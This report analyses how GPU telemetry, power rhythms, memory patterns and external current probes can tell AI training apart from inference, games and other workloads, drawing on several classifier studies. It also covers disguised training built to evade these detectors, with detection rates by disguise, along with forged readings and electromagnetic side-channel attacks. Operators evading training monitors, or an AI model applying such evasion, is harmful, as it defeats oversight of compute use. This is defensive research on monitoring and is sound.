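If all inference looked like a chatbot writing, a simple threshold would work. But a chatbot reading a long prompt also handles many tokens at once, and so does an image classifier working through a folder of photos. Rahman and Tajdari tested how far such cases overlap with training. They ran 286 configurations on an H100 NVL, none of which trained a model, and compared their arithmetic intensity with that of real training runs:

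- 115 configurations of GPT-2 models reading prompts, which matched training almost exactly at 32-bit precision
- 95 of ResNet image classifiers, which entered the training range as the batch grew
- 30 of GPT-2 models writing text, which stayed memory-bound
- 19 of vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, which fell in the range even with one image at a time
- 18 that stored numbers in other formats, which changed the intensity but not the task
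- 9 that kept the forward pass of a training program and removed the backward pass and update

In total, 101 of the 286 (35.3%) fell inside the training range. This isn't a false-alarm rate, because Rahman and Tajdari chose corner cases, and people at home may run such jobs more or less often than the sweep did. All 286 were also neural networks, so the sweep doesn't measure how many games, renders or simulations would fall in the same range.

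The range changes with the size of the numbers used. The reference runs used 32-bit numbers, but most training now uses 16-bit ones, which halves the bytes and roughly doubles the intensity. A rule wide enough to cover every sensible way of training would also include a lot of ordinary inference, while a narrow rule would miss training with unusual settings. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a detector must track how the readings change over time.

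### The rhythm of a training step

Each training step does about the same work on a new batch, so the GPU's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. In Kimpson and colleagues' data-centre simulation, large training runs complete 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, and fine-tuning runs complete 0.3 to 0.7. Power is high while the GPUs calculate, then drops while they exchange gradients.

A home computer with one graphics card has no gradients to exchange, so this drop disappears. The optimizer update still causes a smaller drop, which Gargiulo and Kulp recorded on a single H200. They expect memory bandwidth to limit the update, and a rough calculation supports this. With Adam, the most common optimizer, the GPU reads four numbers for every weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. It then writes three of them back. At 32-bit precision, that is 28 bytes for about a dozen operations,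 or less than half an operation per byte. The arithmetic units are therefore mostly idle, and the current in the supply cables falls.

To measure this dip, Gargiulo and Kulp track how strongly the current fluctuates and compute

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median over the recording).

Forward and backward passes are fairly steady and give a dip depth near zero. LoRA updates that the operator had hidden among inference typically gave about 0.68. An idle moment can also produce a deep dip, but the frequencies inside it differ. During an update, most of the signal lies below 10 kHz, while an idle GPU gives mostly high-frequency noise. The update dip is the signature most specific to training, because it comes from the operation that changes the weights.

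NVML readings taken once a second are far too slow to catch the hidden LoRA updates, which took up about 1% of each five-second recording, or some 50 milliseconds. Sampling once a second also can't resolve any cycle shorter than two seconds, and it can create false ones, so that a training step that takes 1.25 seconds would show up as a five-second rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari therefore use features that cover longer stretches. They compare power, utilisation and memory use with their values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 readings earlier, and search the power readings for the regular pattern of epochs, which are full passes through the training data. Slow home cards might make training easier to detect, since a step that takes several seconds is long enough to see.

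Other programs have rhythms too. Kimpson and colleagues model inference as having no fixed frequency, because a busy server adds and removes users' requests at every step. That reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot at home, which usually serves one person. It processes the prompt in a short burst, then repeats nearly the same work for each token, many times a second. One reading a second is too slow to distinguish those cycles. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes the power draw during token generation as flat, so a home chatbot's power draw should show a series of plateaus, with gaps while its owner reads and types. An AI agent that works through the night would leave far fewer gaps.

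Queued jobs are probably the easiest to mistake for training. An image generator repeats a fixed number of passes, saves the picture and starts the next one. A renderer does the same for each frame of an animation, and a simulation advances in equal time steps and stops now and then to save its results. Any of these could produce a cycle of a few seconds with a short pause in it. Rahman and Tajdari recorded the image generator SDXL, the rendering program Blender and an n-body simulation, but their headline accuracy pools all the workloads, so it doesn't show which one most resembled training.

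The length of the cycle might help with some of these. Training batches are usually the same size, so steps take similar amounts of time, while a crowded frame of an animation takes longer to render than an empty one. But training steps vary as well. Kimpson and colleagues cite cases in which overheating or a busy processor cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. On a home computer, the owner could cause a similar slowdown by opening a game. A detector that looks for one exact frequency will lose the signal when the steps slow down.

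Average power is less useful for identifying training than how power use varies over time. According to *Lit Silicon* (2025), training uses nearly all the power that a data centre sets aside for it. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier work in which training left about 3% headroom for adding machines to the same power supply, compared with about 21% for inference. Much of that gap exists because GPUs that train together reach peak power at the same time. This doesn't apply to a single card, which a demanding game or render can also hold at its power limit.

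### How memory fills up

Training needs memory for activations, the outputs of each layer, as well as for the weights, gradients and running averages. During inference, a program can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Training has to keep them until the backward pass, because computing the weight gradient, GXᵀ, requires the layer's input X.

Training usually fills memory with these items in a fixed order. The program loads the weights, the first forward pass adds the activations, the first backward pass adds the gradients, and the first update adds the running averages. Later steps reuse the same space. PyTorch also keeps freed memory reserved, so NVML should show memory use rising in a few quick jumps and then staying flat, even though the program creates and frees activations within every step.

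Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses two features to capture this shape: the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds and the time it takes to level off. They added these features after one of their own disguised programs evaded an earlier version by reserving its memory before training needed it.

Many other programs also fill memory and then level off, such as a game after loading a level or a renderer after loading a scene. Some chatbot programs reserve a fixed block of memory when they start. Others use more as the conversation gets longer, because they store data about every earlier token, and that slow growth would be evidence against training. LoRA weakens the signature further because its gradients and running averages are tiny, so the last two stairs almost disappear, although the activations still take up space. A monitor started halfway through a run would miss the staircase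 and record only the flat line.

### Traffic between cards

Large training runs spread a model over many GPUs, which communicate at every step. In one common arrangement, each GPU stores only a slice of the model. Before computing a layer, the GPUs collect the missing slices from one another. After the backward pass, they add up their gradients, and each GPU keeps the part for its slice. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier learned to recognise this pattern on machines with up to eight GPUs. None of their nine readings measures traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between data-centre GPUs, so the classifier presumably detected the pattern from utilisation and power.

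Most home computers have only one graphics card, so they don't produce the traffic between GPUs that makes multi-GPU training the easiest kind to detect.

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) explain in *Whack-a-Chip* that consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 can't exchange data with each other directly, so it has to pass through the computer's processor and main memory, which slows training. Nvidia imposes this restriction in its driver, not in the hardware. In June 2024, the start-up Tiny Corp released a modified driver that removes it on the RTX 4090.

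The modified driver probably matters less to a detector than to the person training. An RTX 4090 has no NVLink connector, so its data crosses PCIe and shows up in NVML's PCIe readings with or without the block. Faster exchanges would shorten the pauses between steps, but two cards that send each other similar amounts of data at every step would still look suspicious, because few games use two cards, and two cards rendering separate frames of an animation need to exchange very little.

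With one card, PCIe traffic is a weak clue. A batch of text takes up only a few kilobytes, so ordinary fine-tuning hardly uses the link. When the model doesn't fit on the card, some training tools can keep part of the training data structures in main memory, including the DeepSpeed library that Gupta and colleagues found in Tencent's code. The card then has to fetch them repeatedly, which would produce heavy traffic in step with the training cycle. Running a chatbot that is too large for the card also moves weights back and forth, and games load textures while the player moves, though less regularly. The Kempner dashboard has a category for heavy transfers, but it applies only if the multiprocessors are less than 30% active, so it could miss a training run that overlaps its transfers with computation.

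### Number formats

A GPU can store the same number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Fewer bits save memory and time but give less precision. Scientific simulations often use 64 bits, because small rounding errors can add up over millions of time steps. Graphics mostly uses 32 bits.

Gupta and colleagues describe bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google introduced in 2019, as the de facto standard for training. It covers the same range of values as the 32-bit format but with fewer digits, and on an A100 it can make training up to 2.5 times faster. Nvidia's consumer cards have supported it since the RTX 30 series. Finished models can run at even lower precision. An A100's tensor cores can do 624 trillion operations a second with 8-bit integers, four times as many as with 32-bit numbers, so people who run models at home often compress them to 8 or 4 bits.

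Heavy 64-bit arithmetic is good evidence that a job is scientific computing rather than AI training. The Kempner dashboard classifies a GPU as doing scientific computing if its 64-bit units are active at least 20% of the time and its multiprocessors at least 50%. A lack of 64-bit work is only weak evidence of training, because gaming cards are very slow at it and hobbyists tend to run simulations in 32 bits where they can.

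The lower-precision formats don't separate training from inference. Many people run models in 16 bits, and a LoRA run can use both 4 and 16 bits, storing its frozen weights in 4 and converting them to 16 for each multiplication. Games have also started to use low precision. According to NVIDIA, the upscaling model in DLSS 4.5 runs in an 8-bit format on RTX 40- and 50-series cards. None of the nine NVML readings shows which format a program uses, so a detector would need the more detailed counters.

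### The workloads side by side

In the table, M marks measured entries, D marks entries documented by a manufacturer or a published source, and I marks entries inferred from how such programs normally work. The measured entries for AI work all come from data-centre GPUs. The only measurement on consumer cards is the running time of DLSS 5.

| Workload | Tensor cores | Pattern over time | Memory | PCIe traffic, one card | Number formats |
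|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Little use (I) | One cycle per frame, load varies with play (I) | Jumps when a level loads (I) | Irregular bursts (I) | Mostly 32-bit (I) |
| Game with AI upscaling or DLSS 5 | Active in every frame (D), 8 ms per 4K frame for DLSS 5 at launch (M) | One cycle per frame, load varies with play (I) | As for a game, plus a small network (I) | Irregular bursts (I) | 32-bit (I), plus 8-bit in DLSS 4.5 (D) |
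| Offline rendering | Little use, except for AI noise removal (I) | One cycle per frame, often uneven (I) | Flat once the scene has loaded (I) | Bursts between frames (I) | Mostly 32-bit (I) |
| Simulation | Varies (I) | Regular time steps, pauses to save (I) | Flat (I) | Bursts when saving (I) | 64-bit (D), or 32-bit on gaming cards (I) |
| Mining | Little use (I) | Steady (I) | Flat (I) | Almost none (I) | Integers (I) |
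| Image generation | Heavy use (I) | Regular passes, pause after each picture (I) | Flat once the model has loaded (I) | Low (I) | 16-bit or lower (I) |
| Chatbot inference | Heavy use for the prompt (I), then memory-bound (M) | Burst, then flat power (D), then a gap (I) | Flat or slowly growing (I) | Low if the model fits (I) | 16-, 8- or 4-bit (I) |
| Full fine-tuning | Heavy use (D) | Regular steps with a quiet dip at each update (M) | Staircase, then flat (I) | Low if everything fits (I) | 16-bit (D), some 32-bit (I) |
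| LoRA | Heavy use (I) | Regular steps with a shorter dip (M) | Smaller staircase, then flat (I) | Low if everything fits (I) | 16-bit, sometimes with 4-bit weights (I) |

Judging by these entries, generating a queue of images is the job most likely to be mistaken for a LoRA run on a gaming card. Both use the tensor cores heavily, leave PCIe almost idle, keep memory use steady and repeat every few seconds. At one reading a second, the pause while the program saves a picture could also resemble an optimizer update. Someone with an RTX card could test this by generating images with SDXL for an hour, fine-tuning the same model with LoRA for an hour, and comparing the NVML logs. Because the model and card would be the same, any difference would have to come from the workload.

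## Building a classifier from the GPU's own readings

Comparing logs by eye can work for two jobs, but a detector has to judge any log automatically. The usual way to build one is supervised learning. Researchers record many jobs, label each with what it was, and have a program search for rules that predict the labels from the measurements. The resulting set of rules is a classifier. People usually call this process training too, so below, "fitting" means building the classifier and "training" means the AI work it should detect.

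### Earlier classifiers from a university cluster

The method comes from computing centres, where administrators wanted to know what their hardware was doing so they could use it better. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) describes logs from one university cluster, with GPU readings taken every tenth of a second. The collection holds over two million traces, and *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) still rates it among the most detailed open datasets of its kind.

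*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turned part of the MIT Supercloud Dataset into a public contest, with 3,430 labelled jobs. Entrants had to use one minute of readings to identify which of 26 neural network designs each job was training. The seven readings were GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, free memory, used memory, two temperatures and power draw, all from V100 data-centre GPUs.

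Their best attempt was right 93.02% of the time, using a minute from the middle of each job. It reduced each minute to 28 numbers: the variance of each reading and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much two readings rise and fall together. None of their methods did better than 83.17% on the first minute, possibly because programs load and prepare data in much the same way whatever network they are about to train. A home detector would therefore probably work better if it ignored a job's first minute.

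Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used the whole job instead of one stretch. They cut each log into 100 or 1,000 pieces and kept only the average or the standard deviation of each piece. This raised accuracy from 90% for the best single stretch to at least 95%. Heim and colleagues cited the 95% result when they judged workload classification feasible for cloud companies. But every labelled job in the collection was training a network, so the result shows only how well a classifier can tell one kind of training from another, not whether it can tell training from inference or a game.

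A second possible problem with the 95% is that it may overstate how well the classifier would do on new jobs. To test a classifier fairly, researchers fit it on part of the data and check its answers on the rest. Weiss and colleagues had 19,481 GPU logs from only 3,430 jobs, because many jobs used several GPUs. They split the logs at random, with the same mix of network designs on both sides, and describe no step that kept logs from the same job together. Two GPUs working on one job produce nearly identical logs, so if one log is used for fitting and the other for testing, the classifier can get the answer right by matching the job.

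### From readings to features

Rahman and Tajdari studied how to tell whether a GPU is training at all, which is what a detector has to determine. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in total, comprising 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of non-AI workloads. They took the nine NVML readings once a second, for a total of 445,310 sets.

The runs took about 65 hours of wall-clock time in total, or less than three minutes each on average. A LoRA run at home could last all evening, so start-up makes up a much larger share of this dataset than it would of a home log.

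Next, they cut each run into windows. Their main results use 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds, so each window shares half its readings with the next. A three-minute run gives eleven windows, and the whole collection gave 26,496.

A 30-second window contains 270 numbers, 30 for each signal. Rahman and Tajdari replaced these with 166 features, which are summary figures that a classifier can compare between windows:

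- 117 basic statistics, made up of 13 for each of the nine signals, such as the mean, the highest and lowest values and the spread
- 15 autocorrelations, which measure whether utilisation, power or memory use repeats after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds
- 34 others, including the ratio of power to utilisation, the speed at which memory fills and the share of time the GPU sits idle

Some of these depend heavily on the card, and others hardly at all. The mean power draw of a laptop GPU will always be far below that of a data-centre GPU. The coefficient of variation avoids this problem:

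coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

A card that swings between 90 and 110 watts and a card that swings between 270 and 330 watts have the same coefficient if the pattern is the same. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on the size of the card either. If x₁, x₂, … are the readings in a window and m is their mean, the autocorrelation at a lag of k seconds is

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − m)(xₜ₊ₖ − m) ÷ Σ (xₜ − m)².

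When each training step takes ten seconds, the value is high at a lag of ten seconds because each reading resembles the one ten seconds later. At a lag of five seconds, the value is usually low or negative because readings from the busy part of a step are compared with readings from the quiet part.

### How a random forest decides

A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree puts a new window through a series of yes/no tests that each compare one feature with a threshold. A tree might first check whether the coefficient of variation of power is below 0.08, and the result determines which feature it checks next. After several tests, the window reaches an end point called a leaf. If 90% of the fitting windows that reached that leaf were training, the tree gives the new window a 90% probability of being training.

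To build a tree, a program tries out many features and thresholds and keeps the test that best separates the labels. A common way to score a test is Gini impurity. For a group in which a share p of the windows are training, it is

impurity = 2p(1 − p).

A group's impurity is 0 when all its windows have the same label and 0.5 when the two labels are evenly mixed. Suppose a test divides 100 evenly mixed windows into two groups of 50, one with 45 training windows and the other with 5. Each group has an impurity of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, down from 0.5. The program then splits each group in the same way.

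A single tree grown this way tends to fit chance patterns in its data. A forest reduces this problem by building each tree from a different random sample of the windows and considering only a few randomly chosen features for each test. The trees then make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when the program averages their probabilities. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees and considered about 13 features for each test. If the average probability is above a chosen threshold, the detector reports training.

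They also tried three other methods on the same features. XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, did about as well as the forest (98.14% against 98.21%). A support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a curved boundary, reached 96.19%. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results, reached 89.81%. The gap between logistic regression and the forest suggests that combinations of features matter. For instance, steady power might point to training when memory use is flat and to something else when memory use is climbing.

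### Why the second stage ignores absolute levels

The version that Rahman and Tajdari propose to deploy uses two forests in sequence. The first classifies the job as AI or not AI. If the job is AI, the second classifies it as training or inference.

A single classifier that chooses between training, inference and neither could miss AI work. If it gave a window a 32% chance of being training, 30% inference and 38% neither, it would label the window "neither", even though the combined chance of AI is 62%. With two stages, the first would label this window as AI, and the second would choose only between training and inference.

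The first forest uses all 166 features, including absolute levels such as average power and peak memory. Rahman and Tajdari also list sustained tensor-core use among the signals this stage relies on, but none of the nine NVML readings measures it. Presumably power and utilisation serve as proxies for it.

The second forest used ratios, rhythms and the shape of the curves, but not the absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed, because a forest that uses levels can end up recognising particular models or cards. For example, it might learn that 20 GB of memory in use means training because the only program that used 20 GB was a training program. The other reason for removing levels was that an evader can easily imitate them, but would find it harder to change the pattern over time.

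On a home computer, this design could misclassify a game as AI. The first forest still depends on levels, and a demanding game can use as much power and memory as an AI program. The second forest can then only label the game as training or inference, both of which are wrong. Rahman and Tajdari don't report the accuracy of each stage separately, so their results don't show how often the first stage makes this mistake.

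### Accuracy on held-out runs

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the runs at random into five groups, fitted the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. They kept all the windows from a run in the same group. Neighbouring windows share half their readings, so splitting a run between groups could have leaked training data into the test, as may have happened with the Supercloud results.

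The classifier labelled 98.21% of the windows correctly. It caught 98.90% of the training windows (its recall), and 97.39% of the windows it flagged were training (its precision). It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training windows, and a home computer left on for an evening produces hundreds of windows.

Shortening the window hardly changed accuracy, so a monitor could raise an alarm within seconds. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows, 98.81% with ten-second windows, and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes.

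The five-second result also suggests that this dataset was fairly easy to sort. A five-second window holds only five readings, so it can't show whether anything repeats after 5, 10 or 20 seconds. If the classifier did almost as well without those features, it probably separated most jobs by their power and memory levels or by short-term variation. That might not be enough on a gaming card, where a game can run just as hot and steadily for several seconds.

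Keeping each run in one group still allows the same program to appear in both the fitting and test data. Rahman and Tajdari ran each workload about nine times on average, on different cards and with different settings, so the classifier had usually been fitted on other runs of the program it was tested on. In a stricter test, they left out every run of one workload, fitted the classifier on the remaining undisguised workloads and tested it on the omitted one. Average accuracy was 97.6%. This figure is more useful for home computers, where people often install new software, although the fitting data often included programs similar to the omitted one, such as the same language model in another size.

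### Results on the three consumer cards

The table compares two tests of a classifier. In the first, Rahman and Tajdari fitted and tested it on runs from the same GPU model. In the second, they tested it on one GPU model after fitting it on the other eight.

| GPU | Memory | Fitted on the same model | Fitted on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4050 laptop | 6 GB | 95.14% | 100% |
| RTX 5080 desktop | 16 GB | 99.93% | 100% |
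| RTX 5090, rented in the cloud | 32 GB | 97.57% | 100% |
| Six data-centre models | 40 to 192 GB | 99.43 to 100% | 99.80 to 100% |

The laptop chip scored lowest of the nine when the classifier used only data from that chip. Rahman and Tajdari don't give the number of runs on each card, so the cause could be the hardware or a shortage of examples. A laptop may also slow its GPU to control heat or save battery, which would add variation unrelated to the workload.

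A classifier probably does better on a card it has no data from because the other eight card models supplied far more examples, including runs of the same programs. The perfect scores therefore show that a classifier can recognise familiar programs on an unfamiliar card, which is useful for a home detector because nobody could collect data on every card in use. The scores are much weaker evidence that it could recognise unfamiliar programs on unfamiliar cards, which is mostly what a home detector would have to do.

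Classifiers fitted on a single card transferred much worse. One fitted on a data-centre model was usually over 90% accurate on another data-centre model, but one fitted on a consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre models, no better than guessing. Transfer between consumer cards was also weak. Transfer may be poor because trees can't extrapolate. A tree fitted on a 6 GB laptop chip might divide its windows at 4 GB of memory in use, but nearly every serious job on an 80 GB card uses more than that, so the split would not separate them.

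Rahman and Tajdari consider this failure irrelevant to governance because a regulator could collect data from many GPU models. That is fair for data centres, which use few types of GPU, but dozens of types are in use across home computers, with different coolers, power limits and amounts of memory. The study's three consumer cards all come from the RTX 40 and 50 series, so it does not cover the RTX 20 or 30 series. Rahman's proposal on Manifund to fund follow-up work, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, budgets for six RTX 3090s, but mainly to test sensors outside the chip.

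Motta (2026) used a different method to classify jobs on three consumer cards, an RTX 3050, a 4070 and a 5070. The method used "spy kernels", small GPU programs that collect timing measurements, to sort 30 models into four families of neural network and cryptocurrency mining. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was above 0.90 on all three cards, but only after Motta refitted the classifier with data from each card. The categories don't separate training from inference, so the result mainly adds evidence that consumer cards give off usable signals and that each card may need its own data.

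### No category for games

Of the 185 non-AI runs, 65 were scientific computing, 36 were cryptocurrency mining, 36 were rendering or video processing, 34 were idle GPUs, and 14 were workloads that Rahman and Tajdari describe only as miscellaneous. Anyone adapting the classifier can check whether those 14 include games, because the source code for every workload is in the project's public repository. Even if all 14 were games, they would make up only 1% of the dataset.

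The lack of games in the data hardly matters for a data centre. Rahman and Tajdari were worried about missing data-centre jobs, such as serving a model to many users at once. On home computers, games are probably the most common demanding job, so the published false-positive rate leaves out most of what the detector would have to classify. It also gives a lot of weight to idle GPUs, which should be very easy to tell from training. The rate on games could be higher or lower than 3.06%, and finding out would require recording GPU readings while games are running.

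Recording them properly would take a fair amount of work. Several sessions of one game resemble one another, so the test should leave out whole games and not just sessions, in the same way that the stricter test left out whole workloads. It should also use cards that were not in the fitting data. And the number of games limits how strong a conclusion the test can support. If the true chance of a false alarm on a randomly chosen game is p, the chance of seeing none in n games is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives, for small p,

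p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

A classifier that flagged none of 300 games could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 games with none flagged.

Another option, described in *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, is a one-class method, which uses only examples of training and so needs no catalogue of other software. The verifier learned the power signal of a GPU training language models from the Llama family, then measured how far new recordings were from that reference. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the reference and inference was further away, so the method could separate training from inference on a single GPU.

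A game that nobody had recorded should also land far from the reference, although the experiments included no games. But unfamiliar kinds of training can land far away too. Training ResNet-50, an image classifier, landed far away, and training BERT, an older language model, landed near the boundary. A detector of this kind might avoid flagging gamers but miss people who train image models. That could be acceptable if the rule being enforced covers only large language models.

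### Figures that do not agree

Several of Rahman and Tajdari's numbers contradict each other, though most of the conflicts are minor. They count 19 non-AI workloads in one place and 16 in another, which would bring the total to 152 or 149, but they report 162. Their lowest score for an unfamiliar GPU, on the B200, is 99.4% in the text and 99.80% in the table. Their precision, recall and false-positive rate imply an accuracy of about 98.0%, slightly below the 98.21% they report. Averaging over the five groups could explain that difference.

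Another conflict affects how far a designer can rely on the results. Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.21% as a baseline without adversaries, but it comes from 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised. The figure must therefore include several hundred runs of disguised training, which makes the recall more impressive.

The false-positive rate is harder to explain. Rahman and Tajdari state that the pooled classifier is 100% accurate on new, undisguised workloads, but it also mistook 3.06% of the inference and non-AI windows for training. They disguised only training runs, so those windows all came from undisguised jobs, and the two figures can't describe the same classifier in the same test. Perhaps the 100% comes from a classifier fitted without disguised runs. Adding training that imitates inference to the fitting data would plausibly make the classifier mistake more real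 inference for training. Until someone resolves this, 3.06% is the safer number to plan with.

### Results against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari created the disguised runs over five rounds, acting as both evader and detector. In each round, they devised new ways to make training look like other work, measured how many got past the classifier, and refitted it with the new examples. In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked. The five rounds produced 20 families of disguise.

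A classifier fitted only on honest jobs did badly against some of these. Depending on the family, it detected anywhere from none of the disguised training to all of it. Once examples of a family were in the fitting data, detection rose to 100% in every round. The more realistic test left one family out of the fitting data at a time, to represent a disguise that the defender had not met before:

| Disguised training | Families | Detected when the family was left out |
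|---|---|---|
| One GPU, evader without knowledge of the classifier | 14 | 93.8% on average, 59.1% at worst |
| Several GPUs | 4 | 99.6% or more |
| One GPU, full fine-tuning, evader with knowledge of the classifier | 1 | 87.4% |
| One GPU, LoRA, evader with knowledge of the classifier | 1 | 42.6% |

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage, especially on machines with several GPUs, which matter most for large-scale training. Later in 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp drew a narrower conclusion from the same work. They said that once-a-second NVML readings reliably detect language model training when the operator isn't trying to deceive anyone, but that detection is more complicated when the operator is. The narrower conclusion fits home computers better, because most have one GPU and their owners are most likely to train with LoRA. The hardest row in the table is therefore also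 the closest to a home user who wants to hide their training.

The detection rates also come without false-positive rates. A classifier can catch more training by flagging more jobs of every kind. Without knowing how many non-training jobs the refitted classifiers flagged after each round, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better recognition and how much, if any, came from a lower threshold for flagging.

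Rahman and Tajdari describe the last round as a disaster scenario, in which a developer infiltrates the regulator and steals the classifier. On home computers, nobody would need to steal it if the detector ran on the owner's machine, as part of the driver or the operating system, because every owner would have a copy to take apart. The company behind the detector could keep the classifier on its own servers instead, but then millions of homes would have to send it a second-by-second record of how they use their computers.

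## Measuring power from outside the machine

The detection rates for NVML hold only if the readings are genuine, and the owner of a home computer can replace them with a recording. A meter outside the machine measures the electricity directly, so no program on the computer can forge the result. The owner can evade the meter only by changing the work the GPU does, which usually slows training.

The drawback is that somebody has to install the meter, protect it and collect its data. Gargiulo and Kulp expect an outside probe to need its own regulation, safeguards against tampering, and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the authority. A regulator might manage that in a few hundred data centres, but could hardly do it in millions of homes. Meters further from the GPU are easier to install, but they pick up a weaker signal mixed with the power use of other equipment.

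### Why electricity use reveals the work

A chip uses energy whenever its transistors switch. Kimpson and colleagues start from the standard formula for a chip's power:

P = αCV²f + P₀

Here C is the total capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they store at a given voltage), α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and P₀ is the power the chip uses even when nothing switches. Different kinds of work switch different circuits, so power changes as a program moves from one operation to the next.

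The current in the supply cable also creates a magnetic field, which a sensor can measure without touching the wire. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) used the field around a GPU's power cable to work out the structure of the network the GPU was running. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) picked up electromagnetic leakage from an RTX 4090 through glass from 100 cm away. Xiao, Feng and colleagues built ModelSpy, an attack that recovers a model's structure from several metres away, even through walls. These attacks were designed to steal information about models, not to detect training, but they suggest that a neighbour or someone in a van outside might one day learn something about a home GPU without the owner's consent.

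### A current probe on the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the position closest to the chip. They clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cables of one H200 and took about 10 million samples a second. The coil is a loop that picks up changes in the current through the wires it surrounds. It does not respond to steady current or to changes slower than about 34 cycles a second, so it cannot measure how many watts the card uses.

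The dataset contains 930 five-second recordings. For each of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, it has ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation. The other 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads.

The classifier uses two random forests in sequence, as Rahman and Tajdari's does. Most of its 30 features describe how the signal's energy is spread across frequencies, and none depends on the signal's absolute size. On models left out of the fitting data, it sorted 97% of the recordings correctly into training, inference and non-AI work. Labelling every recording as training would have been correct 55% of the time.

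The inference recordings made the test harder by using the same models and batch sizes as the training runs. But they covered only prompt processing, not answer generation, which takes up much of a home chatbot's time. The non-AI workloads included no games or renderers, so the 97% figure does not cover the jobs a home detector would have to classify most often.

The optimizer update, which briefly lowered the current, was the clearest sign of training. Almost all of the signal's energy was below 20 kHz, so a much slower and cheaper probe might be enough. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%.

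They then made 680 recordings of four kinds of disguised training. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. The table gives the share of training that the classifier detected, with 95% intervals across the seventeen models. In the last column, the fitting data included the other disguises but not the one being tested.

| Training | Fitted on undisguised work only | Also fitted on the other disguises |
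|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% |
| Three disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA-based disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| LoRA-based disguise, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The added rule looks for the brief dip in power during an optimizer update, which features averaged over the whole recording often miss. It can change a recording's classification from inference to training. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it flagged none of their inference or non-AI recordings, so it could not add false alarms on those recordings. It did add some false alarms on recordings left out of the calibration.

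These results compare well with the 43% that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier achieved on its hardest LoRA-based disguise, and the probe needed only five seconds. However, the two studies used different recordings and disguises, so the gap does not reflect the probe alone.

Some evidence also suggests that fitting a classifier to disguised training raises false alarms. Kimpson rebuilt two of these classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tried them on new recordings from an H200. The classifier whose data included disguised training caught all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but it also flagged every window of ordinary prompt processing. The classifier fitted without disguises flagged only 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the three hidden runs completely. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson's version of the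 method reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings. Still, a home chatbot processes prompts all the time, so a detector that reports this as training would be unusable.

### A monitor fitted only to permitted work

Kimpson's main experiment used no examples of training to build the detector. The operator first declares which workloads are permitted. In this experiment, they were a language model generating answers, the same model processing prompts, and an idle GPU. The inspector records the current during each workload and fits the detector to those recordings alone. The detector then raises an alarm if later current looks different from the recordings.

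The model is an isolation forest with 500 trees. Each tree divides the recorded windows at random thresholds until every window is separated. An unusual window takes fewer divisions to separate because it resembles few others, so the average number of divisions across the trees measures how unusual a window is.

The monitor examined five-second windows that started one second apart. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the level that 5% of windows exceeded in other recordings of permitted work. The monitor raised an alarm only when at least three out of five windows in a row exceeded that threshold.

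The experiment recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, and all the AI work used a single small model with 168 million weights. On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 training episodes, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among the permitted inference. The recording cut four short, and the monitor caught the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. That count includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on.

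The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for less than half an hour. No false alarms occurred during inference, but with so little of it, the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour. The test day also included no prompt reading.

This method suits an operator with a short, stable list of jobs, such as a company that serves one chatbot from a rack of GPUs. An alarm means only that the GPU ran something not on the list. During 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. An inspector enforcing an agreement would want both results, because the operator promised to run only the listed jobs.

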